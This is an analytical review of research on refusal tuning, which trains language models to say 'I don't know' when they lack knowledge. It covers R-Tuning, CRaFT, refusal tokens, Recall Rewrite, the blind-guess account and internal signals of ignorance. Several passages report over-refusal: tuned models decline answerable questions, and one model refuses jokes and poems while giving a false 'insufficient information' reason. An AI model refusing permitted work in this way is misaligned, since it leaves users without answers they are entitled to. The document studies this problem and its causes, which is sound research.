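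So some of what the model learned did carry over to other subjects. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that does not depend on a particular task and improves with training on several. Their tests support a more modest claim, because a model that had learned to recognize hard questions in general, without any access to its own knowledge, could produce the same pattern. When they put the training questions to GPT-3.5 five times each, its answers varied more on the ParaRel questions that LLaMA-7B had got wrong (average entropy 0.69) than on those it had got right (0.48). The uncertain set therefore contains many questions that are difficult for other models too. Wording may also help a model tell the two sets apart. For LLaMA-7B, the average perplexity of MMLU questions was 22 in the certain set and 116 in the uncertain one, so the questions it got wrong tended to be strangely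 worded. On ParaRel the difference was small (46 against 52).

They also didn't test R-Tuning on HaluEval after training on only one data set, so their results don't show that training on several caused the improvement.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

Refusal tuning often causes a model to answer far fewer questions correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of search engine users' questions. They attribute the losses to two kinds of conflict in the training labels.

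In a static conflict, two questions with nearly the same internal representation get opposite targets. Suppose the model correctly answered six of ten questions about where minor artists died. The training set then contains six different cities and four copies of "I don't know". If the model could not tell the questions apart, it would minimize its loss by giving each city a probability of 0.1 and "I don't know" a probability of 0.4, so it would refuse all ten. A real model can tell them apart to some extent, or it would not have got six right, so training still pushes it towards refusal, but less strongly.

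Zhu and colleagues looked for such conflicts by comparing the vector of each "I don't know" question with those of the answered questions. Many had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. They argue that correctness is a poor basis for labels because a tiny change in the representation can change which answer ranks first. Certainty, meaning how consistent the model's answers are, changes more smoothly.

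A dynamic conflict arises because the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning. The model may become able to answer a question it got wrong at the start, but the training label for that question is still a refusal. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it. On MMLU, the probability of the right option rose for up to 69% of the questions where it had been below one half.

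That figure overstates the problem because even a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, although the model would still choose the wrong option. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the share of correct replies rose for only 12% of such questions in most runs and for 23% in the largest.

CRaFT removes both kinds of conflict from the training set. It drops questions that the model got wrong but was getting better at during the trial fine-tuning. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent answers. This tends to remove questions that the model consistently gets wrong, so the model gets little training in abstaining on them.

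The score they use to judge the result combines correct and wrong answers:

score = c − w × (c₀ / w₀)

Here c and w are the percentages of questions that the tuned model answers correctly and wrongly, and c₀ and w₀ are the same percentages for the original model. A model that refused questions at random would lose correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so it would score 0, like the original model. The table shows correct answers, wrong answers and the score for Llama 3 8B. The models in the last column were trained on TriviaQA.

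| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 50.0 / 17.0 / 15.6 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 12.0 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 5.0 |
| Plain refusal tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 / 20.4 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 18.8 | 17.2 / 25.6 / −0.1 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 34.0 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 21.5 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 0.4 |

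CRaFT clearly scored higher than plain refusal tuning on MMLU because it gave fewer wrong answers. It also gave fewer correct answers, as it did in seven of the eight comparisons across two models and four data sets, even though it is meant to fix over-refusal. On Natural Questions, both kinds of tuning left Llama 3 with a score close to that of random refusal, and telling the original model that it could say "I don't know" worked best. With the older Llama 2 7B, CRaFT did best on Natural Questions, scoring 6.5 against 4.8 for the prompt and 4.7 for plain refusal tuning.

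The losses probably have other causes besides conflicting labels. In these experiments, refusals outnumbered answers by four to one in the training data, which could make a model refuse too often even if every label were right. Fine-tuning itself also reduced correct answers. When Zhu and colleagues tuned Llama 3 on TriviaQA with ordinary answers and no refusals, its correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, about half the drop that plain refusal tuning produced.

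*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined CRaFT with a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests. Training on safety first and knowledge second substantially reduced the models' general ability and how often they answered correctly, while the reverse order preserved both.

Some labels are also wrong, because R-Tuning asks the model each question once and counts a lucky guess as knowledge. OpenLLaMA-3B got 21% of its MMLU questions right before tuning, less than the 25% expected from guessing, so most of the questions it was labelled "certain" about must have been lucky guesses. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it will be right, then fine-tuning only on the quarter of questions for which this prediction is clearest.

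They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and evaluated it with a score that balances answering what the model knew against refusing what it did not. Compared with R-Tuning, their method raised the score from 74.4 to 77.1 on TriviaQA and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. With Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the gain on Natural Questions was smaller, from 58.7 to 61.6. In their tests too, R-Tuning was no better on Natural Questions than a prompt that allowed the model to abstain, which scored 58.7 with Llama 3 and 59.8 with Qwen3.

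### A threshold for refusals

If a tuned model refuses too much, the developer normally has to change the mix of training examples and retrain it. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, avoid this by adding two special tokens to the model's vocabulary. During training, every refusal starts with one and every ordinary reply with the other, so the model learns to predict which comes first. The developer can then have the model refuse whenever the probability of the refusal token exceeds a chosen threshold. That probability works like a classifier's outlier score, or like the probability of an extra "none of these" class.

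The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline. Ignorance is only one reason to decline, since a request may also be unsafe, lack information or treat the model as a person. The test had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 "contrast" requests, which look similar but should be answered. When the training data included about a thousand contrast examples, adding the refusal word raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.918 to 0.940 and cut the share of contrast requests wrongly refused from 18.2% to 13.3%. Refusing every request would give an F1 of 0.84, because nearly three quarters of the test requests call for a refusal.

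Without contrast examples, the refusal word did not reduce wrongful refusals, which were 31.8% without the word and 32.9% with it. So the contrast examples helped more than the refusal word.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made the model decline more of the requests it should, but also raised wrongful refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. A separate refusal word for each category gives finer control. Setting thresholds of 0.1 for only the two categories that the model refused least often raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and hardly changed wrongful refusals (11.6% and 11.9%). Jain and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test requests, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

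Changing the refusal threshold can change how often a model refuses, but not how it ranks requests by refusal probability. If the model gives an obscure question it can answer a higher refusal probability than a question it can't, no threshold will make it answer the first and refuse the second.

In another experiment, they added about 2,000 refusals to ordinary training data, all for questions about events that happened after the model's training ended or had no clear date. Refusals of TriviaQA questions rose from about 0% to 15%, and refusals of CoCoNot requests unrelated to time rose from about 40% to 50%. When they also added an equal number of answerable questions about dated events, neither rate rose. The answerable questions thus kept the refusals from spreading to quiz questions, but also kept them from spreading to other requests that the model should have declined.

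Jain and colleagues treat the TriviaQA refusals as errors. Some of these refusals may have been correct, because a model of this size doesn't know all the answers. A related version of Llama 3 got a third of the TriviaQA questions wrong in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

### Taking unknown facts out of the answers

The remedies so far change which questions get a refusal. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) also change the answers that aren't refusals. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on sample conversations, whose answers contain facts the model may not have learned. Becker and colleagues suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make up plausible details.

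Recall Rewrite breaks each sample answer into separate claims. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, writes five questions about each factual claim, and the pretrained model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the sample answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

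One sample answer put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. The pretrained model, Qwen3 4B, gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, in all ten replies. The rewritten answer keeps the definition of dark matter but omits the number. Another sample answer correctly attributed a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but the model named U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten replies, so the rewritten answer is a refusal. The entropy version of R-Tuning would have labelled this question "sure".

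In a set of 3,467 conversations, about 79% of the factual claims counted as known, and 302 answers became refusals. The processing cost about $44 and has to be repeated for every new model. *KARL* (2026) also points out this drawback, which applies to refusal tuning in general.

Becker and colleagues then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B refused 4 times, and 36% of its claims were true. After Recall Rewrite, it refused 252 times, and 56% of the claims in its remaining biographies were true. Most of the refusals were sensible, since for 224 of those people, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, it had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Recall Rewrite also reduced the number of true claims from 5,061 to 2,561.

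On a broader set of 500 topics, refusals rose from 2 to 55. In 8 of these cases, at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims had been true. In one of the 8, the drug Lovenox, all 21 claims were correct.

Becker and colleagues tested how the other answers in the training data change the effect of refusal examples. They kept the same prompts, with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and varied only which factual claims the ordinary answers contained. When all the claims were known to the model, it refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were known, it refused 13, and when none were, it refused 4. The same refusal examples therefore had a large effect or almost none, depending on whether the ordinary answers trained the model to state facts it did not have. The answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter, but a difference this large is hard to explain by length.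 The experiment used only one model and one data set. The number of refusal examples also matters. In a separate run with 100 instead of 302, the model refused only 66 biographies.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they also tested refusals on UnknownBench, which pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones. It includes FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ, which replaces nouns in real questions with invented ones. The table gives the percentage of each kind of question that the model refused. The figures for answerable questions are calculated from the precision that Becker and colleagues report, using the fact that there are equal numbers of each kind.

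| Question set | Unanswerable, ordinary tuning | Unanswerable, Recall Rewrite | Answerable, ordinary tuning | Answerable, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57 | 64 | 12 | 23 |
| NEC | 44 | 66 | 12 | 27 |
| RefuNQ | 51 | 79 | 24 | 47 |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. On NEC the model got better at choosing which to refuse, since refusals rose by 22 points on the unanswerable questions and by 15 on the answerable ones. On FalseQA refusals rose more on the answerable questions, and overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. Recall Rewrite has higher F1 scores in the paper on all three sets, at 69% to 70%, but refusing every question would score 67%. As with TriviaQA, some refusals of answerable questions may have been right.

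Other refusals had nothing to do with missing knowledge. On a test of how well models follow instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and riddles. Its refusal to write a joke about a tax official gave "insufficient information" as the reason. The model seems to have learned to refuse creative requests from its training data, where GPT-5 mini had turned some sample answers into refusals for no good reason, including the reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" In seven cases, GPT-5 mini had done so without removing any claims. With ordinary tuning, the model could still handle creative requests.

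## Why refusal examples can affect questions never trained on

After fine-tuning on 302 refusals, the model that Becker and colleagues trained declined to write biographies of more than 200 people, few if any of whom can have appeared in those examples. Similarly, training on Wikipedia sentences can make a classifier less confident about emails. The two methods correspond as follows:

| | Outlier exposure | Refusal tuning |
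|---|---|---|
| Normal data | Texts that belong to one of the classes | Questions the model answers correctly before tuning |
| Outliers | Text from outside the task, such as Wikipedia sentences | Questions the model gets wrong, or questions with no answer |
| Training target | Equal probability for every class | A fixed reply such as "I don't know" |
| Score or output | Maximum softmax probability, compared with a threshold | The reply itself |
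| Test of success | Flagging outliers from new sources with few false alarms | Abstaining on new questions the model would get wrong, and answering the rest |

This is the simplest form of refusal tuning. R-Tuning's "I am sure" and "I am unsure" also provide a score, much like a classifier's.

### Outliers that depend on the model

A Wikipedia sentence is an outlier for the bank's classifier regardless of what the network has learned, but the question of where Hippolyte Le Bas died is an outlier only for language models that can't answer it. A developer can therefore reuse outliers across classifiers but not across language models.

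Many questions also fall between known and unknown. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) put each training question to Llama 3.2 3B five times. The model gave no correct answers to 67% of the medical exam questions, only correct answers to 2%, and a mixture to the other 31%. It gave a mixture to 45% of a set of science questions. R-Tuning has to label each of these questions known or unknown from one reply.

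In the same experiments, a version of R-Tuning flagged 44% to 75% of its correct answers as unknown, depending on the data set. The researchers' alternative flagged only 4% to 22%. It trains the model to add an "I don't know" marker only when all five replies to a question were wrong, and gives more weight to questions the model answers more reliably. A stricter rule would produce fewer flags anyway, but the flags were also more often justified. On science questions, 78% of them were on wrong answers, compared with 48% for the R-Tuning version.

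Known and unknown questions can be worded almost identically, which is partly an advantage. A single quiz collection supplies both kinds in the same style, whereas classifier developers have to work to make outliers that resemble real requests. A language model can't separate the two kinds by a mark like the placeholder in WikiText-2, but it may use other clues, such as how obscure a name looks. Zhu and colleagues found that the two kinds often have very similar internal representations.

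Refusal tuning also has a different training target from outlier exposure. It has to make one particular sentence more probable than every possible answer, so it is closer to adding a "none of these" class.

Finally, fine-tuning can change what a language model knows, whereas training the bank's classifier on a sentence about a river won't turn that sentence into a transfer request. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed that training on new facts can make a model forget old ones. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

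The model lost more accuracy on facts it already knew when the new facts resembled them. Kaplan and colleagues taught it which country each of a million invented places was in. When the places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When they had random identifiers instead, it fell by at most 4 points. They conclude that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored.

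This matters for R-Tuning's main version because its training answers include facts the model got wrong. Learning these facts could make the "unsure" labels out of date or damage what the model knows about similar facts. Replacing the answers with "I don't know" should avoid teaching new facts, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test refusals.

### One guess for every unfamiliar question

Why should a refusal learned on one obscure question affect another? Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the model learns a default response. For a familiar training question, pretraining has already linked the question to its answer, so fine-tuning only has to bring the answer out. An unfamiliar question has no such link, and fitting each one separately is difficult. The model can still lower its loss by learning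 which responses are common among the unfamiliar examples as a group. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the target for example i, and L is the loss. P is a single distribution over responses for the whole group, so it can't depend on the question. The hypothesis is that the model learns this distribution for the unfamiliar training questions and falls back on it when a test question is unfamiliar too.

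With ordinary cross-entropy, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the training targets. Suppose ten unfamiliar questions ask where minor artists died, and the answers are ten different cities. The blind guess gives each city a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. A model that has learned this guess will name some plausible city when asked about an eleventh artist. If the developer relabels all ten questions "I don't know", the blind guess gives that reply a probability of 1, and the loss falls to zero. The model should then refuse the eleventh question as well.

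The formula is too simple if taken literally. On a mixed set of quiz questions, a model that ignored the question when guessing would sometimes name a city when asked for a novelist. A real model can presumably recognize what type of answer is wanted even when it doesn't know the answer. A single default is most plausible for refusals, because "I don't know" fits every type of question.

The account also assumes that the model doesn't memorize the unfamiliar examples, which it can do with enough training. Kaplan and colleagues' model eventually learned about 95% of its new facts, but it learned the question format first. Blind guessing is therefore most likely to prevail over memorization in short fine-tuning runs.

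*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) had already reported evidence of a similar default in networks without a separate fine-tuning stage. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach the best constant prediction for the training set, which for a classifier is the class frequencies. The trend appeared on eight data sets, including Amazon reviews classified by DistilBERT, but it had exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network.

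In the image classifiers examined, the cause seemed to be that unfamiliar inputs produced weaker features in the later layers, so the constants built into the network largely determined the output. If the classes are equally common, this default output splits probability evenly among them, which is also what outlier exposure trains for. For unequal classes, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the class frequencies could be the target instead.

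The 2024 hypothesis is that a pretrained language model's default should come only from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, not from the whole training set.

### Skewed answers and random refusals

Kang and colleagues tested this by changing the targets of the unfamiliar examples in Llama 2 7B's training data. They first used MMLU's multiple-choice questions and counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct option less than about 70% probability. Half the training examples were familiar and half unfamiliar. One training set had target answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The other kept that spread for the familiar examples, but half of its unfamiliar examples had B as the target and half had C.

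On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct option. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each option, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. The researchers plotted the results separately for each correct option, so having more test questions with the answer B or C can't explain the second model's skew.

The skew also supports the idea that the unfamiliar examples set the default. Across the whole second training set, B and C each made up 37.5% of the targets, and A and D 12.5% each. If the model had fallen back on these overall frequencies, its predictions should have approached them, but they shifted towards an even split between B and C.

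For TriviaQA's quiz questions, the researchers sampled twelve answers to each from the pretrained model and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three training sets:

- Every question had its correct answer as the target.
- Familiar questions had their correct answers, and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know".
- The same number of questions had "I don't know", but the researchers chose them at random.

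As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second refused more often. The third also refused, but how often it did so did not depend on how unfamiliar the questions were.

The third model controls for the number of refusals. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training questions are unfamiliar. In the second training set, all 400 refusals go to those questions. In the third, about 160 go to unfamiliar questions and 240 to familiar ones, so the refusal rate is 40% in both groups and familiarity doesn't predict refusal. If practice at saying "I don't know" were enough to make a model refuse unfamiliar questions, the third model should have done so too. It must therefore matter which questions are paired with refusals, not just how many.

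However, random labels also break any link between refusals and how a question looks. If unfamiliar questions tend to contain odd names or awkward wording, the second model could have learned to refuse questions with those features, while the third could not. The control therefore shows that the second model learned something associated with unfamiliarity, but not whether it relied on its own lack of knowledge or on signs that a question is hard.

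### Labels from another model's ignorance

Labels from a different model are a subtler control. They still mark many generally difficult questions as unknown, but they are a less accurate guide to what the model being trained knows. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three sets of TriviaQA labels, based on answers from Llama 2 7B itself, Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B respectively. A question counted as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct.

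The table shows how Llama 2 responded after tuning to test questions that it had or had not known before tuning. The refusal rates are calculated from the shares that Cheng and colleagues report. "Truthful" replies are correct answers plus refusals of unknown questions, as a share of all questions.

| Source of labels | Unknown questions refused | Known questions refused | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
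| Llama 2 | 84% | 43% | 74.8% |
| Mistral | 92% | 61% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan 2 | 97% | 81% | 61.9% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels need to come from the model being trained. The drop in truthful replies is clear, and the model trained on Baichuan 2's labels scored only seven points above the 55% it would have got by always refusing. But the sets labelled by other models also contained more refusals, which could account for much of the drop.

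We can roughly allow for this with d′ ("d-prime"), which converts the two refusal rates to positions on a normal curve and takes the difference. Under its usual assumptions, d′ doesn't change when a model only becomes more willing to refuse. It is 1.18 with Llama 2's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan 2's. So Llama 2 distinguished its known questions from its unknown ones almost as well with Mistral's labels as with its own.

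Two explanations are plausible. Llama 2 may have learned signs of difficulty that apply to many models. Alternatively, the two models' gaps in knowledge may overlap so much that training on Mistral's labels still led Llama 2 to connect refusal with its own uncertainty. Questions that only one of the models can answer would be the most informative, but these totals combine them with all the others.

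### When a guess is worth the risk

In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. If the blind-guess account is right, the model's default should then be whichever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

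2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When abstaining scores 0, answering is better only if p, the probability of being right, is above 0.6. A one-in-four guess on a multiple-choice question has an expected reward of 5 × 0.25 − 3 = −1.75, so the model should abstain. When abstaining scores −3, the same as a wrong answer, that guess is better than abstaining by 1.25 points. Even an answer with a 2% chance of being right scores −2.9 on average, slightly better than abstaining.

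The results on both MMLU and TriviaQA matched the predictions. As questions became less familiar, models that got a reward of 0 for abstaining abstained more often, and models that got a reward of −3 for abstaining guessed more often. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning had trained both kinds of model to abstain 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA. The difference in reward alone then determined whether they abstained or guessed on unfamiliar questions.

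A good default for a group of questions can still be wrong for individual ones. Suppose a model would get 30% of its unfamiliar questions right. Answering them all earns −1.5 per question on average, so if the model treats them all the same way, it does best to abstain, even on those it would have got right. To keep those correct answers, it has to tell which questions it would get right. Later reward designs try to balance these errors in other ways.

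The same idea applies to reward models, which learn to score another model's responses. When every unfamiliar training example was a correct response, Kang and colleagues' reward models increasingly rated unfamiliar test responses as correct, whether or not they were. When every unfamiliar training example was a wrong response, the models increasingly rated unfamiliar test responses as wrong.

One experiment used this effect to improve Llama 2's longer answers. One reward model learned from scored GPT-3.5 responses, which can contain correct facts that Llama 2 doesn't know, so its default score for unfamiliar subjects could be too high. Another learned from Llama 2's own responses, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the claims in Llama 2's biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second. For summaries of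 book and film plots, the figures were 54% and 80%. Training with the second reward model produced about as many true claims as training with the first, and far fewer false ones.

### Evidence from other models

The 2025 version of Kang and colleagues' paper includes further experiments with Mistral 7B, which also supported the hypothesis. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are both old and small by current standards.

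An August 2026 experiment by Becker and colleagues with Qwen3 4B resembles the random-label control more closely than most recent work does. They also kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed, and the model almost stopped refusing to write biographies when the other training answers contained facts it didn't know. On 500 broader topics, refusals fell less steeply. The model refused 97 of them when it knew all the claims in those training answers, 45 when it knew half, and 22 when it knew none.

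The blind-guess account explains the direction of both results. If the ordinary answers contain only known facts, the model mainly learns to refuse when the material is unfamiliar. If those answers contain unknown facts, most of the unfamiliar examples teach the model to supply details it doesn't know.

The numbers fit this explanation less well. In the set with no known claims, refusals made up 302 of 2,079 examples, or about 15%, yet the model refused fewer than 1% of the biography requests. The way it generates text may be part of the reason, since a model that always chooses the most probable opening would never use a reply with a probability of only 15%. But this doesn't explain why the effect was so much weaker on the broader topics.

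### Questions outside the training task

Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions to separate missing knowledge from an unfamiliar style of question. Their results therefore show that refusals can track unfamiliarity within a task, but not that a model trained on quiz questions will also abstain when a question has a false premise or lacks necessary information.

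The hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that a model trained to refuse obscure quiz questions would also refuse questions nobody can answer. For example, a question about which large company's shares will perform best over the next ten years may mention only companies the model learned a lot about in training. Nobody knows the answer, but the subject is familiar, so there is no obvious reason for the model to give the response it learned for obscure quiz questions.

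Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar examples, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. A model may know an artist's name and nationality but not where the artist died. The blind-guess formula gives the best response when the model knows nothing relevant, but it doesn't specify how much the model should know before it answers.

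## What signals of ignorance exist inside the model

A refusal learned on one question can carry over to another only if the two share something the model can detect. On the blind-guess account, they share unfamiliarity, but that doesn't cover questions about famous people that the model gets wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared such errors with errors about obscure people. They conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is drawing on something it learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

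### Two kinds of wrong answer

Asked where Brenda Johnston was born, a model that has learned nothing about her may answer "Portland", which is at least a city. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Chicago", because the two names often occur together in its training data. Cheang and colleagues call the Portland answer an unassociated hallucination and the Chicago answer an associated one. (Their example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there, and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the association can mislead people too.)

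The 12,293 prompts used to collect real errors were based on facts from Wikidata, a free database, and asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of them correctly, and Mistral 7B completed 3,354.

For each wrong answer, they ran the model again but blocked its attention to the person's name, so that the rest of the prompt could not draw on it. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

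JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the blocking, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 and everything else 0.2, and blocking Obama's name reverses these figures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.19. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name only lowers "Portland" from 0.30 to 0.25, it is 0.002.

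An error counted as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral's figures were similar. The threshold is demanding, so the name could still have influenced an unassociated error. For example, an error that depended on the name slightly less than the average correct answer did would count as unassociated.

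Associated errors are mostly about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least viewed group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most viewed group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

### What a probe can detect

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and also tried signals that need no access to the model's internals. The table gives the AUROC for telling Llama's errors from its correct answers.

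| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the last word of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activity at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

With Mistral, the best probe reached 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

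The answer's probability was useless for detecting associated errors because the model was about as confident in them as in its correct answers. The entropy version of R-Tuning would probably label many of these errors "sure". The best probe did better than guessing, and a probe trained on more than 2,000 examples might do better still.

Unassociated errors are easier to detect because they look alike inside the model. Information about the person normally reaches the last word of the prompt in the middle layers, and the model produces its answer from there. When there is little to pass on, the vectors at that position mostly reflect the wording of the prompt. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between two prompts was about 0.5 for unassociated errors and about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. This fits the blind-guess account well, since a model can easily learn one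 response to questions it represents similarly. But the experiment used only four prompt templates, so some of the similarity must come from shared wording that other questions don't have.

Wikipedia page views are the same for every model, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. The probes may therefore be detecting largely how obscure a person is, which is a good guide to ignorance but is not specific to what one model has learned.

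### Refusal tuning on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on 2,000 examples. They trained it to give one of ten refusals on 1,000 questions where it had made unassociated errors, and to repeat its original answer on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the tuned model refused 82% of those where the original model had made unassociated errors, 28% of those where it had made associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

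The model refused associated errors no more often than facts it knew, so what it had learned about refusing did not help it tell the two apart.

After training on 1,000 associated errors instead of unassociated ones, the model still refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common pattern among associated errors, because the subject of each one shapes its vector, as it does for a correct answer.

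The effect on all 12,293 prompts can be estimated from the refusal rates after training on unassociated errors:

| | Before tuning | Refused | Still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 1,034 | 2,472 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 394 | 1,012 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 6,052 | 1,329 |
| Total | 12,293 | 7,480 | 4,813 |

Accuracy among answered questions rises from about 29% to 51%, but the model loses about 1,034 correct answers. Associated errors make up 43% of the remaining mistakes, up from 16%. These figures are calculated estimates, not experimental results. The calculation applies rates from 200 test questions of each kind to the whole set, which includes the training questions, and assumes that the tuned model repeats its original answer whenever it doesn't refuse.

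The estimate also depends heavily on how many obscure people the set contains. If the same rates held for the most viewed group, accuracy would rise from 52% to about 69%, and associated errors would make up more than 60% of the remaining mistakes. A user who mostly asks about famous people would therefore see fewer mistakes than before, but most of them would be the kind that refusal tuning barely affects.

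### Features for known and unknown names

Other researchers have found signals that work across quite different subjects. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Shaheen and Mendelson later used to detect outliers. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

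For each feature, they calculated the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score among the four was highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. A feature for known names was active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine".

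Ferrando and colleagues also checked 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were active more often for these songs, and the features for known names less often. Because they had used all four types of name to choose the features, the result shows that the types share a signal, but not that a detector developed on athletes alone would work on songs.

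The feature for unknown names was also active on "Michael Joordan", although the model has presumably learned a good deal about Michael Jordan. The feature seems to respond to whether the name is recognizable as written, which usually but not always matches whether the model has facts about the person.

These features influence refusals. The chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names when the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names. Removing that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the intervention. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also strong, adding vectors about twice as long as the model's ordinary activations.

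The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so the features already existed when Google trained the model to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed them. This may be one reason a few hundred example refusals can change how a model responds to questions on many subjects. Fine-tuning may only need to connect "I don't know" to a signal that pretraining already produced.

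They also found a way the feature for unknown names might interfere with recall. Strengthening it reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including those that normally retrieve facts about it. Cheang and colleagues saw the same weak flow of information in unassociated errors.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that part of the network in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, makes the model decline to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that this can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact, because recognizing the name turns off the refusal.

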